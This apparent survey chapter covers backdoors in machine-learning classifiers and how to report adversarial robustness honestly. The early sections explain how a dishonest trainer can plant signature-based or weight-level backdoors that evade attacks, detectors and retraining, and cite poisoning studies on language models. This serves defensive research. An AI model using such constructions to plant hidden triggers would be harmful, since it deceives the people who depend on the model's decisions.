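Whether such examples matter depends on who might use them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could build in a secret way to turn any rejection into an approval, for example by changing the last digits of the requested amount, and charge applicants to use it. The bank may not care that such changes exist if nobody can compute them, but a test showing that outsiders cannot compute them gives it little assurance if the company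 can.

### A signature check inside the classifier

The company can build this mechanism, called a backdoor, from a digital signature scheme, which has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The holder of the signing key can compute a short string of bits, the signature, for any message, and anyone can check it with the verification key. Without the signing key, no one can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures for many others. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP.

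Suppose a classifier h takes images of 150,528 colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and a digital signature scheme produces 512-bit signatures. The company reserves the last bit of 513 colour values, one for a target label y and 512 for a signature. The signed message is the rest of the image together with y. The backdoored classifier returns y if the signature is valid and h's label otherwise.

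To change the label of any image, the company picks y, signs the message and writes the 513 digits into the image. No colour value changes by more than 1, so the new image is within 1/255 of the original in the l_infinity norm and within about 0.089 in l_2. Every image therefore has an adversarial example, and true robust accuracy is 0% at every l_infinity radius of 1/255 or more.

Without the key, no feasible attack can find an image on which the backdoored classifier and h differ, even if the attacker reads all the weights. Attacks find only adversarial examples that h already has, so if h has an empirical robust accuracy of 70%, the backdoored classifier does too. Backdoor detectors that search for the trigger have the same difficulty. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a widely used detector, Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces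 each label and flags any label whose perturbation is abnormally small.

A sound verifier cannot prove that the backdoored classifier is robust at 1/255, because that claim is false, so certified accuracy is 0%. The whole gap between this and the 70% empirical accuracy is due to real adversarial examples, although such a gap would normally suggest a weak verifier or a network that is hard to verify.

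Further training may not remove the backdoor either. The signature check outputs "invalid" on every input the bank can produce, so in most implementations its weights have zero gradient and gradient descent leaves them unchanged.

### Which backdoors survive inspection of the weights

Someone who reads the weights may notice the signature check but cannot use it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give two further constructions for networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights.

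| Backdoor | Tests it resists | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check, in any classifier | Tests that only run the classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random Fourier features | Tests that also read the weights and training data | Finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices is hard, even for quantum computers |
| Random ReLU network | Tests that also read the weights and training data | Detecting a planted sparse direction in random data is hard |

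In a random Fourier feature network, each hidden unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is a random Gaussian vector and b is a random number. Training sets only the output weights. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws every g so that g·s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the sign of every hidden unit and therefore the sign of the score. Under the lattice assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish these vectors from ordinary Gaussian ones.

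The trainer tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data would not expose the backdoor unless the proof also covered the source of those numbers.

This version has weaknesses that the signature check avoids. Anyone who sees one input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector s. The perturbation also may not be small by the standards of image benchmarks. For an input with 150,528 values, one choice of parameters gives an s that changes about 388 of them by roughly 2 each, which is impossible for pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

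*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies a more basic problem with the 2022 paper, which does not analyse whether outsiders can find equally strong adversarial examples in its white-box constructions. In the Fourier construction, they can efficiently find stronger ones. Because that construction hides the backdoor, honestly trained networks of this kind must be vulnerable too, since a search that succeeded only on the tampered ones would reveal the tampering. The signature check on a robust h, by contrast, does prevent outsiders from finding its adversarial examples.

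Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that lets its holder find distant inputs with unusually similar outputs. Outsiders provably cannot do the same under standard cryptographic assumptions, and even unlimited computing power can barely detect the backdoor. However, this is the opposite of an adversarial example in a small ball, where nearby inputs have different outputs.

Other work has extended white-box undetectability to larger networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses program obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers pretrained image classifiers, but the clean model in its comparison is the original classifier with random noise added to its weights.

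### Consequences for efficient robustness tests

Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a significant roadblock to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, but a dishonest trainer can produce versions with a white-box undetectable backdoor, which makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples. An efficient robustness test must pass honest and backdoored classifiers almost equally often, or it would detect the backdoor. If the test never passes a vulnerable classifier, it must therefore reject almost every honest, robust one.

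If an efficient verifier certifies most classifiers from some training method at a given radius, that method has no undetectable backdoor within that radius, because the verifier would detect it. Training networks to be easy to verify therefore also protects against hidden triggers. The argument that backdoors can be undetectable assumes that the test receives only the classifier and perhaps the training data. An honest trainer could also supply a proof of robustness, which a dishonest trainer could not do for a backdoored classifier.

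### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging the classifier's score over random noise added to the input, as in randomized smoothing. For a bounded score, this limits how much the averaged score can change between nearby inputs, even if the original classifier has a backdoor. But the user has to guess how large the backdoor's perturbations are, and more noise lowers accuracy. A trainer who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger perturbations.

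Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, also point out that a malicious trainer can mislabel the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, so that smoothing reliably returns the wrong label. The smoothed classifier is then robust at that input in the sense used for l_p balls, even though its label is wrong.

An alternative is to query the model far from the input. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a few secretly chosen pairs. To add x and y, the user picks a random u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the results. The numbers in each query look random, so the queries rarely hit a rigged pair, and a majority vote over several choices of u removes most remaining errors. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* develops similar methods for tasks whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial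 or certain Boolean functions, including shallow decision trees. Labels for photographs have no known structure of this kind, so these guarantees do not yet extend to the image classifiers on the leaderboards.

### Hardness on the defender's side

The hardness of forging signatures can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines robustness as a game. A challenger trains a classifier and draws a fresh test input with its label. The attacker sees the input and label, can query the classifier, and wins by returning an input within the allowed distance that the classifier mislabels. A classifier is computationally robust with risk R if no polynomial-time attacker wins with probability noticeably above R. An attacker with unlimited computing power can win on every test input that the classifier mislabels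 or that has an adversarial example, so its best winning probability is one minus the true robust accuracy.

Garg and colleagues prove that the two kinds of attacker can have very different chances of success. They start with any classifier that has adversarial examples, and measure distance by the number of changed bits. The source of the data attaches a signature and a verification key to every input. A new classifier returns the old classifier's label if the signature is valid, and refuses to give a label otherwise.

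A polynomial-time attacker who alters the input would have to forge a signature for the altered version. Substituting their own key does not help, because an error-correcting code protects the stored key, and replacing it would take more changes than the rules allow. An attacker with unlimited time can take an adversarial example for the old classifier and try every signature until one is valid. If the old classifier mislabels 5% of inputs normally and 90% under an unlimited attack, the new one mislabels at most about 5% under polynomial-time attacks and at least 90% under unlimited ones.

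The robustness in this construction depends entirely on the signatures. A camera that signed its photographs could protect them from later changes, but not from someone who puts a sticker on a road sign before the camera takes the picture. Garg and colleagues also give a version that always returns a label, but in that version the correct label is whether a signature is valid. They leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have this kind of robustness. They also cite an earlier result showing that, for some tasks, a polynomial-time attack can find adversarial examples with relatively few changes. That result applies when input coordinates are independent and distance is the number of changed coordinates.

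They also prove a converse. Suppose polynomial-time attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on a task whose data a fast program can generate. Then a fast program can also generate logical formulas that are almost always satisfiable but that no polynomial-time algorithm solves, except with negligible probability. The program trains a classifier, draws a test input, and writes "this input has an adversarial example" as a formula. Combining many such formulas makes the result reliably hard. The defender therefore needs problems that are hard on average, which NP-hardness is not known to provide, even if P ≠ NP.

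### Flagging inputs that an attack can change

Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack, which flags an input when an exact attack on it succeeds, combines both kinds of robustness. Within epsilon, its guarantee holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

Beyond epsilon, the defence protects only by making adversarial examples hard to compute. The attacker needs an x' within some larger radius that the model labels wrongly, and every input within epsilon of x' must get the same wrong label. This search has the same two levels as robust training ("there exists" followed by "for every"), and Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether such an x' exists is Sigma-2-P-complete. Running the defence exactly is NP-hard, so defeating it is harder still in the worst case, if NP and Sigma-2-P differ.

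This hardness disappears for an easy classifier. For example, suppose a classifier returns "positive" when its single input x is below 0.6, and Counter-Attack runs with a radius of 0.2. Starting from x = 0.3, an ordinary attack has to reach 0.6. To avoid a flag as well, the attacker must reach 0.8, where every input within 0.2 is also "negative". The attacker must therefore move x by 0.5 instead of 0.3, but computing the new target takes one addition. Marro and Lombardi also expect the defence to be easy to fool in practice when the attacker's radius is much larger than epsilon.

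They consider versions that require less computation. If the defence uses a heuristic attack, it flags only inputs that are not robust, but it may miss some of them. If it uses a lower bound on the distance to another label and flags every input that the bound cannot show to be robust, no adversarial example within epsilon passes, but the defence also flags some robust inputs.

With the signature backdoor, an exact Counter-Attack would flag every image, because each has a triggered version nearby. A heuristic Counter-Attack cannot forge a signature, so it would pass ordinary images on which h is robust. It would easily catch triggered images, because changing one bit of a valid signature makes it invalid and the label reverts to the one h gives. The trainer could use an error-correcting code to make the trigger tolerate some noise, and the defender would then have to test larger changes.

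### Is computational robustness enough?

Modern cryptography relies on attacks that exist but take too long to carry out. Someone with unlimited time could forge any digital signature of the kind described above, and people use such signatures anyway. A similar argument for classifiers needs four premises:

1. An adversarial example does harm only if someone finds it.
2. Attackers have limited computing power.
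3. Finding an adversarial example for this classifier takes more computing power than they have.
4. Nobody holds information, such as a key, that makes the search easy.

The claim that only discovered examples do harm is reasonable for deliberate attacks. If adversarial examples are common enough for random noise to produce them, an attacker can find them by random sampling, so the classifier is not computationally robust either. But accidental changes, such as a dirty lens, do not follow the evaluator's noise distribution, so a safety claim that covers them needs separate evidence.

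Attackers have limited computing power, but their limits may be far above the evaluator's. An evaluator has to divide computing power among thousands of test images, while an attacker can use all of it on one. Designers of signature schemes allow for powerful attackers by choosing a long enough key. A longer key adds a little computation for honest users and is meant to add vastly more for a forger. Ordinary adversarial training has no known setting that increases an attacker's computation so much more than the defender's.

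The least secure premise is that the search is too hard. For signatures, this premise rests on a precise assumption about typical instances and many years of failed attempts to break it, whereas for a trained classifier it usually rests on a few failed attacks. NP-hardness does not fill this gap, because the general problem can be NP-hard even if every network that people actually train is easy to attack. In the game that Garg and colleagues define, a successful attacker can disprove the claim by playing, provided that training and drawing test data are fast. A public challenge could therefore build up evidence for the claim over time, though never a proof.

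Better algorithms can also overturn a hardness assumption after a classifier is in use, and an attacker who has a copy of the classifier can wait for them. To keep their signatures short, Garg and colleagues assume one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 rule out every such function computable by a circuit whose number of logic gates is proportional to the input length. Functions that need much larger circuits may still take exponential time to invert, and the algorithms do not refute the weaker assumption behind the signature backdoor.

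The last premise, that nobody has a key, depends on who controlled the training. A bank that buys a classifier from a company it does not trust cannot rule out a key by attacking the classifier. It would need a proof of robustness, control over the training or a defence that works without detection. An organisation that trains its own network on other people's data faces a narrower threat. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if an attacker influences training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the defender can feasibly learn any trigger rule the attacker installs. If training on those examples teaches the network the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too.

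Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker could install it and the defender could reconstruct it. When the secret was complex enough to make the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get if triggers are rare. It also does not cover a trainer who tampers with the random numbers or edits the weights, as in the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

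## What an empirical robustness number establishes

Researchers who report accuracy under attack often justify this by pointing to the difficulty of computing robustness exactly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, write that worst-case robustness is often computable in theory but usually intractable to compute exactly, so evaluators have to approximate it. Li and colleagues call NP-completeness an intrinsic barrier that keeps exact verifiers from reaching common network sizes. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, infer from NP-hardness that relying on exact solvers is computationally prohibitive. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

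1. Deciding robustness exactly is NP-hard.
2. So, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method gives the right answer on every network.
3. The networks in defence papers are beyond the reach of exact solvers.
4. So evaluation has to rest on attacks.
5. A failed attack does not show that no adversarial example exists.
6. So the reported figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

The conclusion is correct, but it does not depend on the first four steps, and step 3 does not follow from step 2.

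### From "every network" to "these networks"

The first two steps concern all ReLU networks together, while step 3 concerns particular networks. Only running solvers on those networks can support it.

Each student network in Melis and colleagues' work has the same architecture as its teacher, so NP-hardness applies equally to both. Yet α,β-CROWN could settle robustness for most images on the students but not on the teachers. The difference comes from training, which the hardness theorem does not cover.

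Verifiers can sometimes handle networks trained on adversarial examples too. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, report that in 2021 the best verifiers needed up to five minutes per instance to settle as many as 80% of instances on a small adversarially trained network. They give this as evidence that verifiers are slow, but it also shows that step 3 was false for most of those instances.

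Step 3 could be true even if P = NP. A polynomial-time algorithm that took n^20 steps for a network with n units would need 10^60 steps for 1,000 units, which is too many to run.

Authors can run a verifier instead of appealing to NP-hardness. Running it on 100 random test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, takes at most 28 hours on one machine and shows how much of the test set the verifier can settle.

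Relaxations give lower bounds on robustness in polynomial time, so Step 4 must also assume that these bounds are useless. Otherwise, attacks would not be the only source of information about a network. The bounds often are useless for networks trained on adversarial examples because, according to Li and colleagues, most relaxations cannot certify high robustness for such networks. But developers choose how to train their networks, so their reliance on attacks is partly a result of that choice.

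### An upper bound without any hardness

Step 5 holds for any search that examines only some of the points in a ball, and step 6 follows directly from it. Neither step requires the underlying problem to be hard.

The linear classifier from the background section, with weights (2, −3, 6) and a score of 2.1, shows that an empirical figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, even when the exact answer is easy to compute. By the distance formula, the input has an adversarial example within an l_infinity radius of 0.25, but only about 1% of the ball changes the label. An attack that tries 100 random points in the ball misses that region 36% of the time. On a test set of such inputs, this attack gives an empirical robust accuracy of about 36%, while the true value is 0%.

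A proof that P = NP would therefore not make the figures on today's leaderboards exact. Someone would still have to run the new algorithm on each network, and the algorithm would have to be fast in practice.

The empirical robustness figure can exceed the true one because images that survived the attack may still have adversarial examples. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time tool can decide whether they do for every network. The hardness theorem does not establish how wide the gap is for a given defence, or whether another hour of attacks would close it, so it does not justify leaving out an adaptive attack.

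### Two defences with overlapping ranges

Suppose a team tests two defences on the same 1,000 images, at the same radius and in the same norm.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Images still correct after all attacks | 640 | 580 |
| Images certified robust | 420 | 500 |
| Images undecided | 220 | 80 |
| True robust accuracy on these images | 42.0 to 64.0% | 50.0 to 58.0% |

A leads by 6 points under attack and B leads by 8 points in certified accuracy. The true difference could be anything from 14 points in A's favour to 16 points in B's, so the ranking is undetermined.

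Whether A or B is more robust depends on the undecided images. A is ahead if more than 160 of its 220 are robust, and B is ahead if fewer than 80 of them are, regardless of B's own undecided images. A new attack that broke 141 more of A's images would lower A's upper bound to 499, below B's certified 500, and prove that B is more robust on this test set. Comparing the midpoints, 53% and 54%, doesn't show which is more robust, because there is no reason to expect the true value to lie near the middle of its range.

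Published ranges can be much wider. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) evaluates document classifiers against an attacker who replaces words with synonyms. This is not an l_p perturbation, but certificates still give a lower bound on robust accuracy and attacks an upper bound. For one classifier, the paper reports a lower bound of 0% and an upper bound of about 50%.

More verification can narrow a range without changing the network. Maleki and colleagues put the upper bound for an MNIST network at 48%. A slow verifier with tight bounds certified only 22% of the images, partly because it failed to converge on some of them. They then ran a faster, looser verifier first and counted an image as certified if either one succeeded. This raised the certified share to 36%, which narrowed the range from 26 points to 12, and cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72.

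### More images do not correct the attack

The test images are a sample, so a different 1,000 would give slightly different counts. For a share of 64%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. Test sets of this size are common. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran AutoAttack on 1,024 images.

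Adding this error at both ends gives a range for defence A's robust accuracy on all images from the same source. The table shows what the range would be for larger test sets if the shares stayed the same.

| Test images | Range for defence A |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38.9 to 67.0% |
| 10,000 | 41.0 to 64.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 41.9 to 64.1% |

Testing more images narrows the range towards 42 to 64%, but no further. Suppose the attack missed adversarial examples for 150 of the 640 images, so that true robust accuracy is 49%. On a larger test set, it would still miss them for about 15% of all images, and the measured figure would converge on 64%. An error bar of 3 points around 64% already excludes the true value, because it describes how precisely the team has measured accuracy under this attack rather than true robust accuracy.

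The normal approximation behind the 3-point margin can fail for small samples or for shares near 0 or 100%. Mangal and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to relate certified accuracy on a test set to certified accuracy in general. The inequality holds for any share and sample size, and gives a margin of 4.3 points for 1,000 images.

A claim about a training method, rather than one trained network, must also account for variation between training runs. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* repeated each training run with three random seeds, and some runs produced classifiers that gave nearly every document the same label. Testing a single good run on more documents would not have revealed this. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) advises researchers in the neighbouring field of backdoor defences to repeat their experiments and report the average and standard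 deviation.

### Pairs of figures that do not bound the same quantity

An empirical and a certified figure form a range only if they measure the same quantity. Their denominators often differ, because many papers report attack success as a share of the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, while certified accuracy is a share of all images. If defence A labels 800 of its 1,000 images correctly and 640 of those are still labelled correctly under attack, its robustness is 80% by the first count and 64% by the second. With a certified accuracy of 42%, the range is therefore 22 points, not 38.

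*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out this mismatch in its own results but still attributes a gap of up to 30 points between its attack and certified figures to a conservative certificate, although the different denominators alone would widen the gap. Its attack figures also come from adversarial examples made for a different model and measured in l_infinity, while its certificates are for l_2.

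*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) likewise plots certified l_2 accuracy against accuracy under l_infinity attacks. As with randomized smoothing, an l_2 certificate implies little l_infinity robustness in high dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, a certified l_2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only up to an l_infinity radius of about 2.3/255.

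The term "empirical robust accuracy" can also mislead, because papers use it differently. Maleki and colleagues use it for the share of inputs that their verifier certifies, which is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while Mangal and colleagues use it for the share that survives attacks, which is an upper bound.

### What carries over to other conditions

The 640 survivors of defence A support three claims. The first is that true robust accuracy on these images is at most 64%, and no later result can raise that limit. This would refute a claim of 70% on the same images, but not necessarily the idea behind the defence. Tramèr and colleagues make this distinction about their re-evaluations, which tested whether the original evaluations were adequate, not whether the techniques had merit.

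The figure also measures how the network performed against the named attacks with a stated amount of computation, so it can be used to compare defences under those conditions. A leads B by 6 points under attack, which is more than the sampling error of the difference, about 4.3 points even if the two defences' results are unrelated from image to image. These attacks therefore succeed less often against A than against B on images from this source. The reason may be that A is more robust or that the attacks are less suited to it.

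Successful attacks and robustness proofs for one set of perturbations also apply to some other sets, but failed attacks do not. An upper bound on robust accuracy remains valid for any larger set that contains the original, such as a ball with a larger radius. A proof for a ball also holds for every smaller set inside it. An attack that fails at 8/255 proves nothing about 4/255, since it may have missed an adversarial example in the smaller ball too.

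A model can therefore do well against one kind of attack and badly against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Robustness, measured by the worst result across attacks, was below random guessing.

The figure does not carry over to other data either. Carlini and colleagues note in the 2019 guidelines that even a proof for every test image does not cover any other image. If the test images were sampled at random, they give an estimate for new images from the same source, but not for photographs from a different camera or for inputs an attacker selects because they are easy to change.

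Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, look for such vulnerable inputs. They select training images that a reference model places close to a boundary between labels, replace each label with the model's second choice, and train the defended network on the altered data. They then attack the images whose new label the network has learned, trying to restore the original label. With 1% of the training set altered and standard adversarial training, the attack succeeded on 91.10% of these images, while attacks on ordinary images at the same radius of 8/255 succeeded on 36.82%.

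Robust accuracy on the test set hardly changed, so an average can hide a group of very vulnerable inputs. But Jung and Szyller selected these images for being near a boundary and gave them labels that conflict with those of similar images, so we should expect a high success rate. The result does not show that the ordinary robust accuracy was wrong. As they point out, a robust accuracy of 64% already allows for many adversarial examples, although a single one would refute a certificate.

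Future attacks can only lower the best known upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. The true robust accuracy doesn't change while the network stays the same, so a 2020 figure and a 2026 figure may differ only because the later attacks are better.

### Should authors have to provide certificates?

Requiring certificates would change which defences succeed. B would beat A by 8 points, although A may be up to 14 points more robust. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs to heuristic tests where proofs were possible, but noted that the best heuristic defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude better than that of provable defences. A certificate requirement would have excluded those heuristic defences, however robust they actually were, because of the limits of verifiers.

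Attacks also work on any network whose output someone can compute, and they find failures that ordinary testing misses. In an example from the 2019 guidelines, a system fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have about a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, while a directed search may find it quickly. On small networks, Marro and Lombardi found that pooled attacks came within a few per cent of the exact distances. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that shared leaderboards also make attack results comparable.

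The best argument for certificates is that they cover attacks nobody has invented yet. Mangal and colleagues prove that a classifier's certified accuracy is a lower bound on its accuracy against every attacker who stays within the radius. They assume that a small perturbation never changes the correct label and that inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart. No future attack within the radius can therefore bring defence B's accuracy on the test images below 50%. Such an attack might bring A's accuracy below 64%, although it cannot succeed on the 420 images with proofs. Certificates also remove the incentive to develop defences that only make a particular attack fail.

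Mangal and colleagues add that, when classes are far enough apart, some function is perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify, so these goals are compatible in principle. But this does not show that training can find such a function, and in practice certified networks have been much less accurate than the best empirical defences at the same radius.

Other researchers doubt that even valid certificates provide much security. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that a certificate guarantees only that the model's label stays the same near an input. The label may be wrong, and the input may itself be an adversarial example. They warn that users may mistake certificates for complete protection, which would make the certificates "security theater", and that an attacker who can see certified radii learns where not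 to search.

The objection applies to certificates issued for new inputs after deployment, not to certified accuracy on a labelled test set, which counts only correctly labelled inputs. Even after deployment, a certificate is informative if attackers stay within the radius. Suppose an attacker moves an image by at most epsilon, and the result receives a certificate of radius epsilon. The original image lies in the certified ball, so the attack has not changed the model's label. An adversarial example made from a correctly labelled image can receive such a certificate only if the attacker moved the image by more than epsilon or used a change that the norm does not cover, such as a rotation. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for bounded attackers, so their disagreement with Mangal and colleagues is mainly about whether real attackers stay within the bound and whether users understand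 it.

Someone who must rule out every attack within the radius can use A's 420 proofs but not its other 220 survivors. Rejecting A would be premature for a researcher looking for promising training methods. Journals and conferences could serve both readers by asking authors to run a verifier and publish the result, even if the verifier certifies nothing, without setting a minimum score.

### Guidance on testing and reporting

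The 2019 guidelines ask authors to begin with a precise threat model: what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, a claim of robustness cannot be tested. Critics have to respect it too, so an adversarial example outside the stated radius may be interesting but does not refute the claim. The main recommendations for reporting are:

- Give accuracy without any attack, alongside accuracy under attack.
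- Plot accuracy against the radius, up to a radius at which every attack succeeds.
- List the attacks with all their settings, including the number of steps.
- Release the code and the trained network used in the evaluation.
- Compare with the lowest figure that anyone has found for an earlier defence, not the figure its developers first published.

A plot of accuracy against perturbation size can reveal errors that a single accuracy figure does not. For images scaled from 0 to 1, an l_infinity perturbation of size 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, so if a classifier does better than guessing at that radius, the attack is faulty.

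Carlini and colleagues also recommend combining attacks image by image. Suppose one attack leaves 700 of defence A's images correct and another leaves 690. Reporting only the stronger attack gives 69%. But the two may succeed on partly different images, and if only 640 stay correct under both, 64% is the tighter bound. They suggest testing whether an attack has run long enough by doubling its steps and checking that the success rate does not rise.

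They warn against using the checklist as a pass/fail test, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some strong defences do not. AutoAttack became popular partly in response to this advice, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*.

More recent guidance adds that naming the attack is not enough. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best results of all the attacks combined. APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. An author who reports only "robust accuracy under APGD" therefore omits details that could change the figure greatly. Even a score of 100% would mean only that an attack matched these combined results, since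 all the attacks could have missed the same adversarial examples.

Their benchmark also gives every attack the same budget, counting each run of the network and each gradient computation. *AutoAdvExBench* encourages researchers to report the resources their attacks use, so that readers can tell whether a better result comes from a better method or a larger budget.

Rando and colleagues ask authors to state whether they are studying a real security problem or a well-defined scientific one, because the two need different evidence. Robustness in an l_p ball is at best a necessary condition for security against real attackers, who need not stay inside the ball.

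Much of this fits into one sentence. For defence A, on CIFAR-10, it could read:

> On 1,000 random test images, at an l_infinity radius of 8/255, true robust accuracy is between 42.0% and 64.0%. The lower bound is the share of images that α,β-CROWN proved robust within 1,000 seconds per image. The upper bound is the share still classified correctly after both AutoAttack and an adaptive attack with 1,000 steps and 10 restarts. Each bound has a 95% sampling error of about 3 points.

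A robustness result should be reported with the accuracy without attack, the software versions and a link to the trained network. If the verifier certifies nothing, the result should be stated as "true robust accuracy is at most 64.0%", followed by the attacks, the sampling error and the number of images on which the verifier ran. In most published results, authors omit "at most" and write that a defence "achieves" 64%.
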